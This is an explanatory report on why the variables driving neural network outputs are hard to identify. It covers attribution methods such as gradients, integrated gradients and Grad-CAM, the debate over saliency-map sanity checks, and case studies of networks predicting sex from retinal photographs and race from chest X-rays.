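# Why it is hard to identify the variables that drive the outputs of unsupervised models and deep neural networks

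## What it means for a variable to drive an output

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the kinds of steps and their order. An automatic procedure then uses large amounts of data to set the constants in those steps, and there may be billions of constants. These networks read medical scans, score credit applications and write text. Their outputs are often accurate, but even the people who built a network usually cannot say which parts of the input were responsible for a particular output. The problem is worse for unsupervised models, whose training data contain no right answers, because it may be unclear what their outputs mean.

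### Models, layers and training

In this report, a model is a rule that takes quantities, called input variables, and returns an output. An input variable might be an applicant's income, the brightness of one pixel, or a word in a sentence. The constants in the rule are its parameters, and training sets them. Typically, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs are from a target, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

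A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input variables by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, the rectifier, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second layer does the same to the first layer's results, and a deep network has several such layers. A middle layer produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input variables, such as incomes or pixels, until the final layers turn it into an output. The patterns that affect these numbers, such as an edge in a picture, are called learned features. The network acquires them during training, without anyone specifying or naming them.

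Models differ in whether people have labelled their training data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act covers their software, use a spam filter as an example of a supervised model. People have marked each training e-mail as spam or not, and training fits the model to those labels. Their example of an unsupervised model is one that groups chemical compounds by similarity in the search for new drugs, without anyone having specified the groups. The Commission also counts self-supervised models as unsupervised. These models learn to predict targets taken from the data itself, such as missing pixels or the next piece of a sentence, which is what language models first train on.

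Most models stop changing once training ends, but some keep adjusting their parameters while in use. The European Commission notes that such a system may then return a different result for the same input.

### A scorecard and a two-unit network

A lender might use a simple scorecard that computes an applicant's score as 3*a* + 2*b*, where *a* is years in the current job and *b* is the number of loans repaid. One more year in the job adds 3 points for every applicant, regardless of how many loans they have repaid. The weights fully describe how the score responds to each variable.

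Even here, how much of a score is *due to* a variable depends on which input we choose to compare against. An applicant with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1 scores 14. Compared with an input of zeros, *a* accounts for 12 of those points and *b* for 2. Compared with a typical applicant, who has *a* = 4 and *b* = 3 and scores 18, *a* accounts for nothing and *b* for the whole shortfall of 4. Numbers meant to measure each input variable's share in one output are called attributions, and the input used for comparison is called the reference input.

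A network with two rectifier units can compute the distance between two inputs, *a* and *b*. One unit computes *a* − *b* and the other *b* − *a*, each replacing a negative result with zero, and the output is their sum, |*a* − *b*|.

| *a* | *b* | First unit | Second unit | Output | Effect of raising *a* slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | output rises |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | output rises |
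| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | output rises (as it does if *a* falls) |

The effect of *a* depends on the input. At (1, 0), raising *a* increases the output, and at (0, 1), raising it lowers the output by the same amount. Over a set of cases split evenly between the two sides, the average effect is zero, the same as for a variable that the network ignores. Dropping the signs before averaging gives 1 for both *a* and *b*, but a network that computes *a* + *b* would have the same averages even though it behaves quite differently.

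Attributions don't identify a single driving variable either, because they depend on the reference input. The input (1, 0) has an output of 1. It differs from (0, 0) only in *a*, so measuring from (0, 0) attributes the whole output to *a*. Measuring from (1, 1) attributes it all to *b*, the only variable that differs. Both reference inputs have an output of 0, and nothing in the network makes one a better choice than the other.

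The network can still be understood. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) compares a rectifier to a simple tax system in which a different rule applies below a threshold. And "the output is the gap between *a* and *b*" is a complete explanation, even though it can't be divided into a part about *a* and a part about *b*.

Larger networks multiply the trouble. On one side of the line *a* = *b* the small network is a scorecard with weights 1 and −1, and on the other side it is a scorecard with weights −1 and 1. Any network of rectifiers is a patchwork of this sort. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), which also builds absolute values out of pairs of rectifiers, gives the largest possible number of patches for a single layer of *m* units with *n* input variables:

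$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{m}{j}$$

With 100 units and 10 input variables, there can be up to about 19 trillion patches, and the weight on a variable can change from one patch to the next. Trained networks often compute a nearly linear function, as Søgaard points out, so many neighbouring patches may be nearly alike. But anyone who wants to use a single set of weights for the whole network has to show that the patches are nearly alike.

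### Four questions about one variable

People who ask whether a variable "matters" may be asking whether it correlates with the output, whether the model contains information about it, whether changing it would change the output, or whether it causes the outcome in the world. Each question can have a different answer. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows several of these differences by defining when a variable does *not* matter in each sense and constructing tiny data sets in which the definitions give different answers.

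Correlation is the easiest to measure, but it can miss variables that drive the output and pick out variables that don't. Let *a* and *b* be two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. The network above then computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Someone who records only *a* and the output will find no relation between them, because the output is 1 half the time whether *a* is 0 or 1. Once *b* is also known, *a* determines the output. Raskutti and colleagues use this function to show that a variable can be useless alone but decisive in combination with another. A search that tested variables one at a time would discard both of the network's inputs. Conversely, a patient's age may correlate well with the output of a model that receives only blood pressure.

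A model can contain information that its output does not depend on. In the two-unit network, the first unit is above zero exactly when *a* is the larger input, and the second exactly when *b* is. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read a property out of an embedding, could therefore identify the larger input without error. The output does not reveal which input is larger, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but showing that anything downstream depends on it takes further work.

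A variable's effect on a model's output can be easy to state even when the inputs that activate it are hard to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a learned feature that makes a language model produce words related to reputation whenever it is active. The inputs that activate this feature have no simple description, so a researcher who looked only for correlations with the input text would struggle to say what it is.

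One can test whether *changing* a variable changes the output by altering it, holding the other inputs fixed and running the model again. The result depends on the starting input. A small raise doesn't change the tax bill of a person who earns far less than the tax threshold, even though income strongly affects the bill over its whole range. Raskutti and colleagues therefore distinguish between irrelevance everywhere, irrelevance near one input, and a slope of zero at a single point. A zero slope is the weakest of these conditions because the output may still change with any step away from that point, as *x*² does at zero.

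Duplicated variables make it even harder to tell which variables drive a model's output. Suppose two columns of a data set record the same quantity. Model A returns the second column, and model B returns the average of the two. Their outputs match on every case in the data, so no measure of accuracy can distinguish them, even though only B uses the first column. The outputs differ only when the columns differ, which could never happen in a real case. For example, given a 2 in the first column and a 0 in the second, A returns 0 and B returns 1.

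Retraining the model without the variable answers another question, which is how much the variable adds to prediction. When two identical variables hold all the information about the outcome, removing either one leaves the predictions just as accurate, but removing both leaves the model nothing to predict from. The result also depends on the kind of model. In another example in *Null importance*, the second variable is the square of the first, and the outcome equals that square. The second variable adds no information to the first, but a linear model still needs it to predict the outcome.

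Whether a variable causes the real-world outcome is a further question, and probably the one people most want answered. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) distinguishes the real-world variable from the model input that records it. Editing the recorded number changes only the input. For example, if a model forecasts flu from cough syrup sales, changing the sales figure would strongly affect the forecast, but banning cough syrup would not prevent flu. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes the general point that standard supervised training captures associations, so a high importance score does not show whether the variable is a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, or neither.

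A true cause can also have an importance score of zero. If salt raised the risk of stroke only through blood pressure, adding salt intake to a model that already had exact blood pressure readings would not improve its predictions. Random assignment makes a variable's correlation with the outcome reflect its causal effect, but few of the data sets used to train large models come from randomised experiments. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) proposes calling a variable's usefulness to a model its "importance" and its effect in the world its "impact". It argues that practitioners routinely confuse the two, probably making some business and medical decisions worse.

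The definition of "drive" matters in arguments about discrimination. A lender may say that its model does not use an applicant's sex because sex is not an input, and this is true in the sense that there is no such input to edit. Approval rates for men and women may still differ, because occupation is an input and is correlated with sex. Raskutti and colleagues show that well-known definitions of fairness differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires the decision to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, while counterfactual fairness requires that an intervention on the attribute leave the decision unchanged.

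### One output or the whole model

A rejected applicant wants to know what produced that one refusal, while a regulator may care more about what the model responds to across all applicants. The scorecard's two weights answer both questions, but |*a* − *b*| requires a different answer for each. "Raising *a* raises the output" is correct at (1, 0) but wrong as a description of the whole network. "The output is the gap between *a* and *b*" describes the network, but a person at (1, 0) must still work out which way to move. Many tools produce a general account by averaging explanations of single outputs, which can mislead, as the zero average above shows. Shapley values, a widely used rule for dividing an output among its input variables, still require the user to choose which question to ask.

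Explaining a single output can also be hard simply because the input is long. Søgaard gives the example of a classifier for film reviews. In a favourable review of 50 words, four positive words may outweigh two negative ones, which a reader can easily follow. In a review of 100 words, there may be eight positive words and four negative ones. As the text grows, the list of relevant words soon becomes too long to hold in short-term memory, even though the method is the same.

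An output can also be explained by tracing it to particular training examples instead of parts of the input. Similarly, a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer, instead of pointing to a patch on the scan. Søgaard judges explanations based on training examples generally unreliable for neural networks, because two identical copies of a network, trained on the same examples in a different order, end up influenced by different examples. The concern here is with explanations that point to parts of the input.

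### Three kinds of opacity

"Black box" is a loose term, and some black boxes are easy to open. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first arises when a company or state keeps a system's workings secret. The second arises because most people lack the technical skill to read code, let alone a table of weights. The third comes from the scale and form of the computation. Training adjusts many parameters at once to reduce an error, and nothing in that process makes the resulting steps easier for a person to follow.

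Disclosure can remove secrecy and education can supply skill, but neither does much about scale and form, which are the subject from here on. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had put all the weights of its Kimi K3 model online. Anyone can now download its 2.8 trillion parameters, but having them does not explain why the model writes a given sentence. Companies that keep their weights private face the same problem, even though they have both the access and the expertise. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, likewise says the behaviour of general-purpose models is often "difficult to predict, even for developers".

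Philosophers disagree about what produces this kind of opacity. Søgaard helps narrow down the causes by starting with a model that anyone can follow, adding one property of deep networks, and checking whether the model is still easy to follow. For example, the starting model might be a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, that returns 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is exclusive-or again, which is nonlinear but easy to follow in this form, so nonlinearity alone cannot make a model opaque. If the tree has a million nested rules, however, even an expert cannot say why an input led to an output, so on this test size alone is enough to make a model opaque.

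Besides size, several more specific obstacles recur in practice. Learned features have no names, so a researcher may find the pattern behind an output but have no word for it. When several variables or learned features carry the same information, removing one may leave the output unchanged even though the model was relying on it. Variables can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on the values of others, and if they are correlated, changing one alone can create a case unlike any real one. When training data have no labels, people may not agree on what the output means, and therefore on what needs explaining. The data or the parameters also change over time, which can make a correct explanation wrong.

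## Predicting sex from photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, seen through the pupil. Arteries and veins spread out from the optic disc, a pale oval where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision, lies to one side of the disc and has a small pit called the fovea at its centre. Eye doctors take these photographs to look for glaucoma, damage from diabetes and other diseases. The photographs also reveal the patient's sex, which eye doctors had not known.

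While looking for signs of heart disease in photographs of the retina, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues found that neural networks could also predict a patient's sex (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; final version in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2018). They trained the networks on about 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 patients, with labels including age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. On new patients, the network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that if it received a random photograph of a man's eye and a random one of a woman's, it would score the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. The AUC was the same for British volunteers, most of them white, and for American diabetes patients, most of them Hispanic.

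Ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the man's eye in each. They were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing, and 31 people who had never worked with such photographs did equally well. AUC also measures success on pairs, so the doctors' 51.6% can be compared directly with the network's AUC of 0.97.

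The input variables are pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own. No doctor had noticed any difference between men's and women's retinas, so the features the network learned to use had no names, and researchers had no candidates to test.

Poplin and colleagues looked for the source with heatmaps, which colour an image according to how much each region contributes to the output. Their heatmaps display the weights from soft attention, a design in which the network computes a weight for every region and multiplies the region's learned features by it. But the maps came from separate networks, one for each prediction, which were smaller and less accurate than the network with the AUC of 0.97, so strictly speaking they describe only the smaller networks.

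Three ophthalmologists then examined 100 maps for each prediction without knowing what the maps were meant to explain. They agreed that the optic disc was highlighted in 78% of the maps for sex and the blood vessels in 71%. For body mass index, 99% of the maps highlighted nothing specific. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) points out that the ophthalmologists also repeatedly reported that the macula was highlighted in the maps for sex.

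The maps differ between predictions, so they contain some information. However, the disc, vessels and macula are most of what is visible in a healthy fundus photograph. A bright patch over the disc could mean that the prediction depends on the disc's size, shape or colour, or on the vessels crossing it. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe this as the general weakness of heatmaps, which show "where" a pattern is but not "what" it is.

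### How gradients become heatmaps

Many heatmaps start from the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output *f* with respect to each input variable:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Each slope measures how fast the output changes when one variable changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. A computer can find all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, the same procedure used to adjust the parameters in training. Colouring each pixel by the size of its slope gives the simplest heatmap.

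The function *f* = *ab* outputs 6 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. The slope for *a* is *b*, and the slope for *b* is *a*, so the gradient is (3, 2). The gradient correctly predicts that raising *a* from 2 to 2.01 raises the output from 6 to 6.03. However, it does not divide the output between the variables, since the slopes sum to 5. Some tools multiply each slope by the value of its variable, but here that gives 6 for each variable, and the sum of 12 is twice the output.

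A gradient can also be zero for a variable that determined the whole output. Suppose a model outputs *x* when *x* is below 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, even though the output is 1 and would have been 0 at *x* = 0. This problem, called saturation, is common in classifiers, which usually convert a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). The slope shrinks as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. At a score of 0 the probability is 50% and the slope is 0.25, while at a score of 5 the probability is 99.3% and the slope is below 0.007. Taking the gradient of the score instead of the probability avoids saturation at this last step, but units inside the network can saturate too.

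Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring slopes along a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*. It averages each variable's slope over the path and multiplies the average by the distance that the variable moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

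For *f* = *ab* with the reference (0, 0), the path is (2*t*, 3*t*) as *t* goes from 0 to 1. The slope for *a* is 3*t*, which averages 1.5, and *a* changes by 2, so its attribution is 3. The slope for *b* is 2*t*, which averages 1, and *b* changes by 3, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions add up to the full output of 6. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. It averages 0.5 over a distance of 2, so the attribution of *x* is 1, again the full output.

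Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for the reference input. Mathematicians have since proved that completeness does not ensure that the attributions show how the output responds to changes in the input.

As with the two-unit network, the attributions depend on the reference input. In that example, *a* receives all 6 points if the reference is (0, 3). For photographs, the usual reference is a black image. A black pixel then has an attribution of zero under any network, because it is the same as in the reference, and a dark pixel tends to get a small attribution because it differs only slightly. This could be a problem for photographs of the retina, since one of the sex differences that researchers eventually confirmed is a darker area in men's eyes.

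Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju and colleagues in 2017, uses learned features instead of pixels. The later layers of many image networks consist of grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned feature is present at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and averages the slope of the output over every cell of a grid, which gives the grid a single weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero. For grid *k* with *Z* cells *A*<sup>*k*</sup><sub>*ij*</sub>:

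$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Suppose *f* is the score for "male". One learned feature has a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 4 at the optic disc, and another has a weight of −1 and a strength of 3 at the macula. The disc gets a value of 2 on the map. The macula's total is −3, which the map shows as zero. The macula therefore looks the same as an area that has no effect on the score, although it is strong evidence for "female".

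Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In VGG16, the network that Delavari and colleagues used, the last grid has only 14 by 14 cells for the whole photograph. To sharpen the map, they multiplied it pixel by pixel with a second map from guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at each rectifier on the way back. The combined map, called Guided Grad-CAM, is detailed enough for individual vessels to stand out.

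### Scrambling the network

Detail of this kind can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap explains a trained network, ruining the network should change the heatmap. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object.

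Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some of these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. The sharpest edges in a fundus photograph are those of the vessels and the rim of the optic disc. Guided Grad-CAM highlights these same places in the retinal studies, so it is hard to know how much of the highlighting is due to the network and how much to the edges in the photograph.

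Other researchers objected to the test. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that integrated gradients had looked insensitive because the comparison ignored the sign of the attributions and included pixels identical to the reference, which have an attribution of zero regardless of the weights. After they corrected for both problems, the attributions from trained and random networks were uncorrelated. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task could produce some of the similarity, and they got different results on tasks they designed.

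Binder and colleagues (2023) raised probably the most damaging objection. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still work, and whatever was strongly active there is likely to still have a large influence on the output. Even a correct explanation should therefore stay partly the same. They also showed that meaningless maps can score well, because noise changes a lot when the network does. The test is therefore a poor way to rank methods, and passing it does not show that a map is faithful to what the model computes. It is still useful as a warning against judging a heatmap by how sensible it looks.

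*AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a review from May 2026, still recommends Grad-CAM and similar heatmap methods for checking that a model uses biologically plausible structures such as vessels instead of artefacts. A heatmap that highlights an artefact can expose a bad model, but highlighted vessels are weaker evidence that the model uses them, since a scrambled network can produce such a map too.

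### From regions to things one can measure

One way around the problem is to build a network whose output can be divided among regions of the photograph. Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues did this in *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, using a network that scores each small patch separately and then averages the scores. Because the output is this average, a map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed to it. The BagNet did about as well as Inception-v3, the unrestricted design that Poplin and colleagues had used. Patches from the optic disc gave mostly evidence for "male", and patches from the macula gave mostly evidence for "female".

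A small patch cannot contain both the disc and the fovea, so the BagNet evidently predicts sex without measuring the distance between them, though an unrestricted network might use that distance. The BagNet could still use quantities that add up across patches, such as the total length of the vessels. It is still unknown what makes the BagNet score a patch of the disc as "male".

Korot and colleagues also found evidence that the fovea helps predict sex, by comparing eyes with and without foveal disease. They trained a network on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with foveal disease. The difference suggests that the network uses the fovea, although eyes with foveal disease may be unusual in other ways. The network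 was also correct for 77% of photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, so at least some of the information it uses remains in poor photographs.

Meanwhile, ophthalmologists had been proposing explanations. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists several, including the thickness of the optic nerve head and traces of mascara. The team tested some of them with its own network. One explanation involved the X chromosome. Most women have two, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork, so if the network relied on this pattern, it should not have classified their eyes as female. It classified 33 of 36 as female, and the team dropped the idea.

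They also covered parts of the photographs with grey squares. The output changed most when the squares were around the optic disc and, in about half of the cases, at the centre of the macula. So they marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but neither their sizes nor the distance between them separated men from women. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified with confidence, they noticed that the angles between the vessels leaving the disc differed between men and women. They built an online quiz around this difference, with a tutorial and 50 practice photographs. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%, which was better than chance but far below the network's 82.9%, so the angle was at best a small part of what the network was using.

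Delavari and colleagues searched more systematically, using heatmaps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them with measurements on photographs that had not been used in training. Their network performed much worse than Poplin's, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, because they had only 4,746 photographs for training and testing. Besides Guided Grad-CAM maps, they made altered photographs that maximised the network's response for one sex. The "male" versions acquired thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The team drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures, each about something measurable, such as the area of the disc or the number of branches in the vessels.

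Nine of the 14 differences appeared in a first set of 100 photographs. The team retested those nine on 400 other photographs, correcting for testing many hypotheses at once, and five remained. Men's vessels have a greater total length, more branches and more nodes, where branches meet or end. They also cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the ring around the optic disc is darker in men. The area of the disc had looked clearly different in the first set, but not in the second. None of the three hypotheses about the disc itself was confirmed, although heatmaps had highlighted the disc from the beginning.

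The differences are small. In the second set, men had 349 nodes on average and women 333, but the standard deviation in both groups was more than 50. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone shown one man's eye and one woman's eye who always guessed that the eye with more nodes was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

People could nevertheless learn to use the differences. After about 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists picked the man's eye in 65.9% of pairs and the inexperienced group in 66.2%. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, thinks the remaining errors suggest that there are more differences to find, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute. The training combined an explanation of the differences with 50 practice pairs that included the correct answers, and no group had only the practice. Some of the improvement may therefore come from unnamed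 patterns that people learned from the examples, much as the network did.

A larger gap in the argument is that the measurements show that men's and women's eyes differ in these five ways, but not that the network uses the differences. Showing that it does would require altering only the vessels in the photographs and running the network again.

Lang and colleagues trained an image generator together with a classifier, so that the generator had to reproduce whatever the classifier responded to. The generator has many internal settings, and each tends to control one visible property. A program turns each setting up and down, records how much the classifier's output changes, and picks the settings with the largest effect. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then looks at pairs of images that differ in one of these settings and tries to name the difference. For sex, the method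 produced differences in the fundus that the team believes were previously unknown.

The panel still has to describe what each setting changes, and a setting may change two things at once. The method can also turn up causes unrelated to anatomy. Lang and colleagues found that make-up in photographs of the outside of the eye was linked to predictions of low haemoglobin. For retinal diseases, *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology* (Ilanchezian, 2025) reports altered photographs that experts could not tell from real ones.

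A hypothesis based on a heatmap can be wrong when nobody has yet measured the highlighted features. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to predict sex from retinal photographs of people with diabetic retinopathy, after matching the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The team suggests that diabetes may damage different parts of the retina in each sex, and that women are perhaps more prone to swelling of the macula.

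That may be right, and if so it would matter for treatment. Delavari and colleagues' earlier maps of healthy eyes highlighted the same regions in both sexes, which supports the idea. But in UK Biobank, whose volunteers are mostly healthy, the BagNet's evidence for "male" had already appeared at the disc and its evidence for "female" at the macula. Since Grad-CAM removes evidence against the predicted class, this division would produce different maps for men and women even without diabetes. Delavari and colleagues say that the maps do not show which features or lesions the network uses, and they present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

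### How far named measurements get

A Japanese group started instead with measurements that doctors already understood. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) uses 42 of them: four angles of the main vessels, the angle from the disc to the fovea, how oval the disc is, and 36 measurements of colour taken at nine places. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these measurements into a probability, which serves as a score from 0 for a masculine fundus to 1 for a feminine one. The group's earlier work with these measurements found that women have more oval discs, a greener area around the disc, and vessels that run closer to the fovea.

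The paper, published in March 2026, gives the accuracy of this method as 80.4% and contrasts it with 97% for AI. The 97% is Poplin's AUC of 0.97, not an accuracy. An AUC measures success on pairs of photographs, whereas accuracy is the share of single photographs classified correctly. The 80.4% is probably also an AUC, since the paper gives the AUC as its measure of accuracy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, another paper from the group, reports the group's earlier result of 77.9% as an AUC.

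The scores themselves allow a check. If the scores of men and women follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and the cut-off is halfway between the centres. Men in the study averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in both groups, so *d* is about 1.26. That gives an AUC of 0.81, very close to the published 80.4%, and an accuracy of only about 74%. The same conversion turns Korot's AUC of 0.93 into an accuracy of 85%, not far from the 86.5% that they measured.

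| Method | Eyes tested | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, Poplin and colleagues | UK Biobank and US diabetes screening | 0.97 | about 91% (estimate) |
| Network, Korot and colleagues | UK Biobank | 0.93 | 86.5% |
| Same network | Moorfields, all patients | – | 78.6% |
| Same network | Moorfields, healthy fovea | – | 85.4% |
| Network, Dieck and colleagues | UK Biobank | – | 82.9% |
| 42 measurements, Yamashita and colleagues | Kumejima, healthy eyes | 0.80 | about 74% (estimate) |

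If the 80.4% were an accuracy, the measurements would fall between Korot's 86.5% in UK Biobank and 78.6% at Moorfields, and the network's advantage would almost disappear. On the more likely reading, the measurements are about 11 to 13 points behind the network on healthy or mostly healthy eyes. Neither comparison is exact, because the populations differ and none of these studies tested a network and the 42 measurements on the same eyes. Yamashita and colleagues studied 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over on one Japanese island, and excluded eyes in which they could not take the measurements. At Moorfields, 43% of the photographs showed disease at the fovea.

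Colour makes it especially difficult to say which measurements a network depends on. Most of the 42 measurements are of colour, but Dieck and colleagues evened out the colours of their photographs before training and still reached 82.9%. Their network's outputs differed noticeably between the original and the evened-out photographs, which suggests that colour does carry information about sex. It seems that a network can use colour when it is available but can also predict sex without it.

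A network that can recognise sex can also appear to recognise traits that are correlated with sex. In the Kumejima data, smokers had clearly more masculine scores than non-smokers, averaging 0.39 against 0.57. The difference disappeared within each sex, and arose overall because 69% of the men smoked but only 15% of the women. A model that predicted sex perfectly but detected no effect of tobacco on the eye could label every man a smoker and every woman a non-smoker, and be right for 77% of these people.

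## Predicting race from chest X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally cannot do. As with predicting sex from retinal images, nobody knew what in the image made this possible. This time, though, researchers had many possible explanations to test, including body shape, bone density, disease and the settings of the X-ray machine. They removed or controlled for these one after another, and the predictions stayed better than chance. The information is spread so widely through the image that removing any one part of it has little effect on the predictions.

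Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' race from three large collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. They tested each network on the other two collections as well, and the AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Networks trained on other kinds of image also predicted race, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

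The labels record patients' self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and point out that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. This gives little reason to expect a single anatomical sign that separates the groups. They worried that if a model for detecting disease also recognised race and made more mistakes for Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice.

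### When either of two variables is enough

Ablation means removing or replacing part of an input to see what changes, and occlusion is ablation by covering part of an image. Ablation works well when each variable has a separate effect, as in the lender's scorecard, but it can fail when one variable can stand in for another. For example, one model might output the larger of two inputs, max(*a*, *b*), and another the smaller, min(*a*, *b*). Both inputs are 1, and removing a variable means setting it to 0.

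| | max(*a*, *b*) | min(*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 |
| *a* removed | 1 | 0 |
| *b* removed | 1 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

When *a* and *b* are both 1, removing either one has no effect on their maximum because the other is still 1. Someone who ablated one variable at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the output falls to 0 when both are removed. For the minimum, the same method overstates the variables' effects. Removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, twice the output being explained.

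Keeping one variable and removing the rest exposes the redundancy in the maximum, since *a* alone still gives 1. With more variables, though, a complete search requires trying every combination. An image cut into nine patches has 512 combinations, and 20 suspected variables have more than a million.

### Eliminating the suspects

Gichoya and colleagues first tested how well each variable that might explain the model's predictions could predict race without the image. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms themselves. The diagnoses in patients' records gave between 0.52 and 0.61.

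Variables that each predict race weakly might still predict it well in combination, as in the exclusive-or example. So the team gave three models age, sex, diagnoses and body shape together. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.65, and two models built from decision trees, which can pick up interactions, had AUCs of 0.64. Networks that received the images had AUCs above 0.95.

Recorded variables are only summaries, however. Body-mass index, for example, doesn't capture where the fat and muscle are, which an X-ray shows. The team therefore also tested networks within groups of patients who had a similar body-mass index, and the AUCs stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.95. However, when the team trained a network on X-rays in which diseases were equally common in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75. The article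 does not discuss this drop, some of which could be due to a smaller training set.

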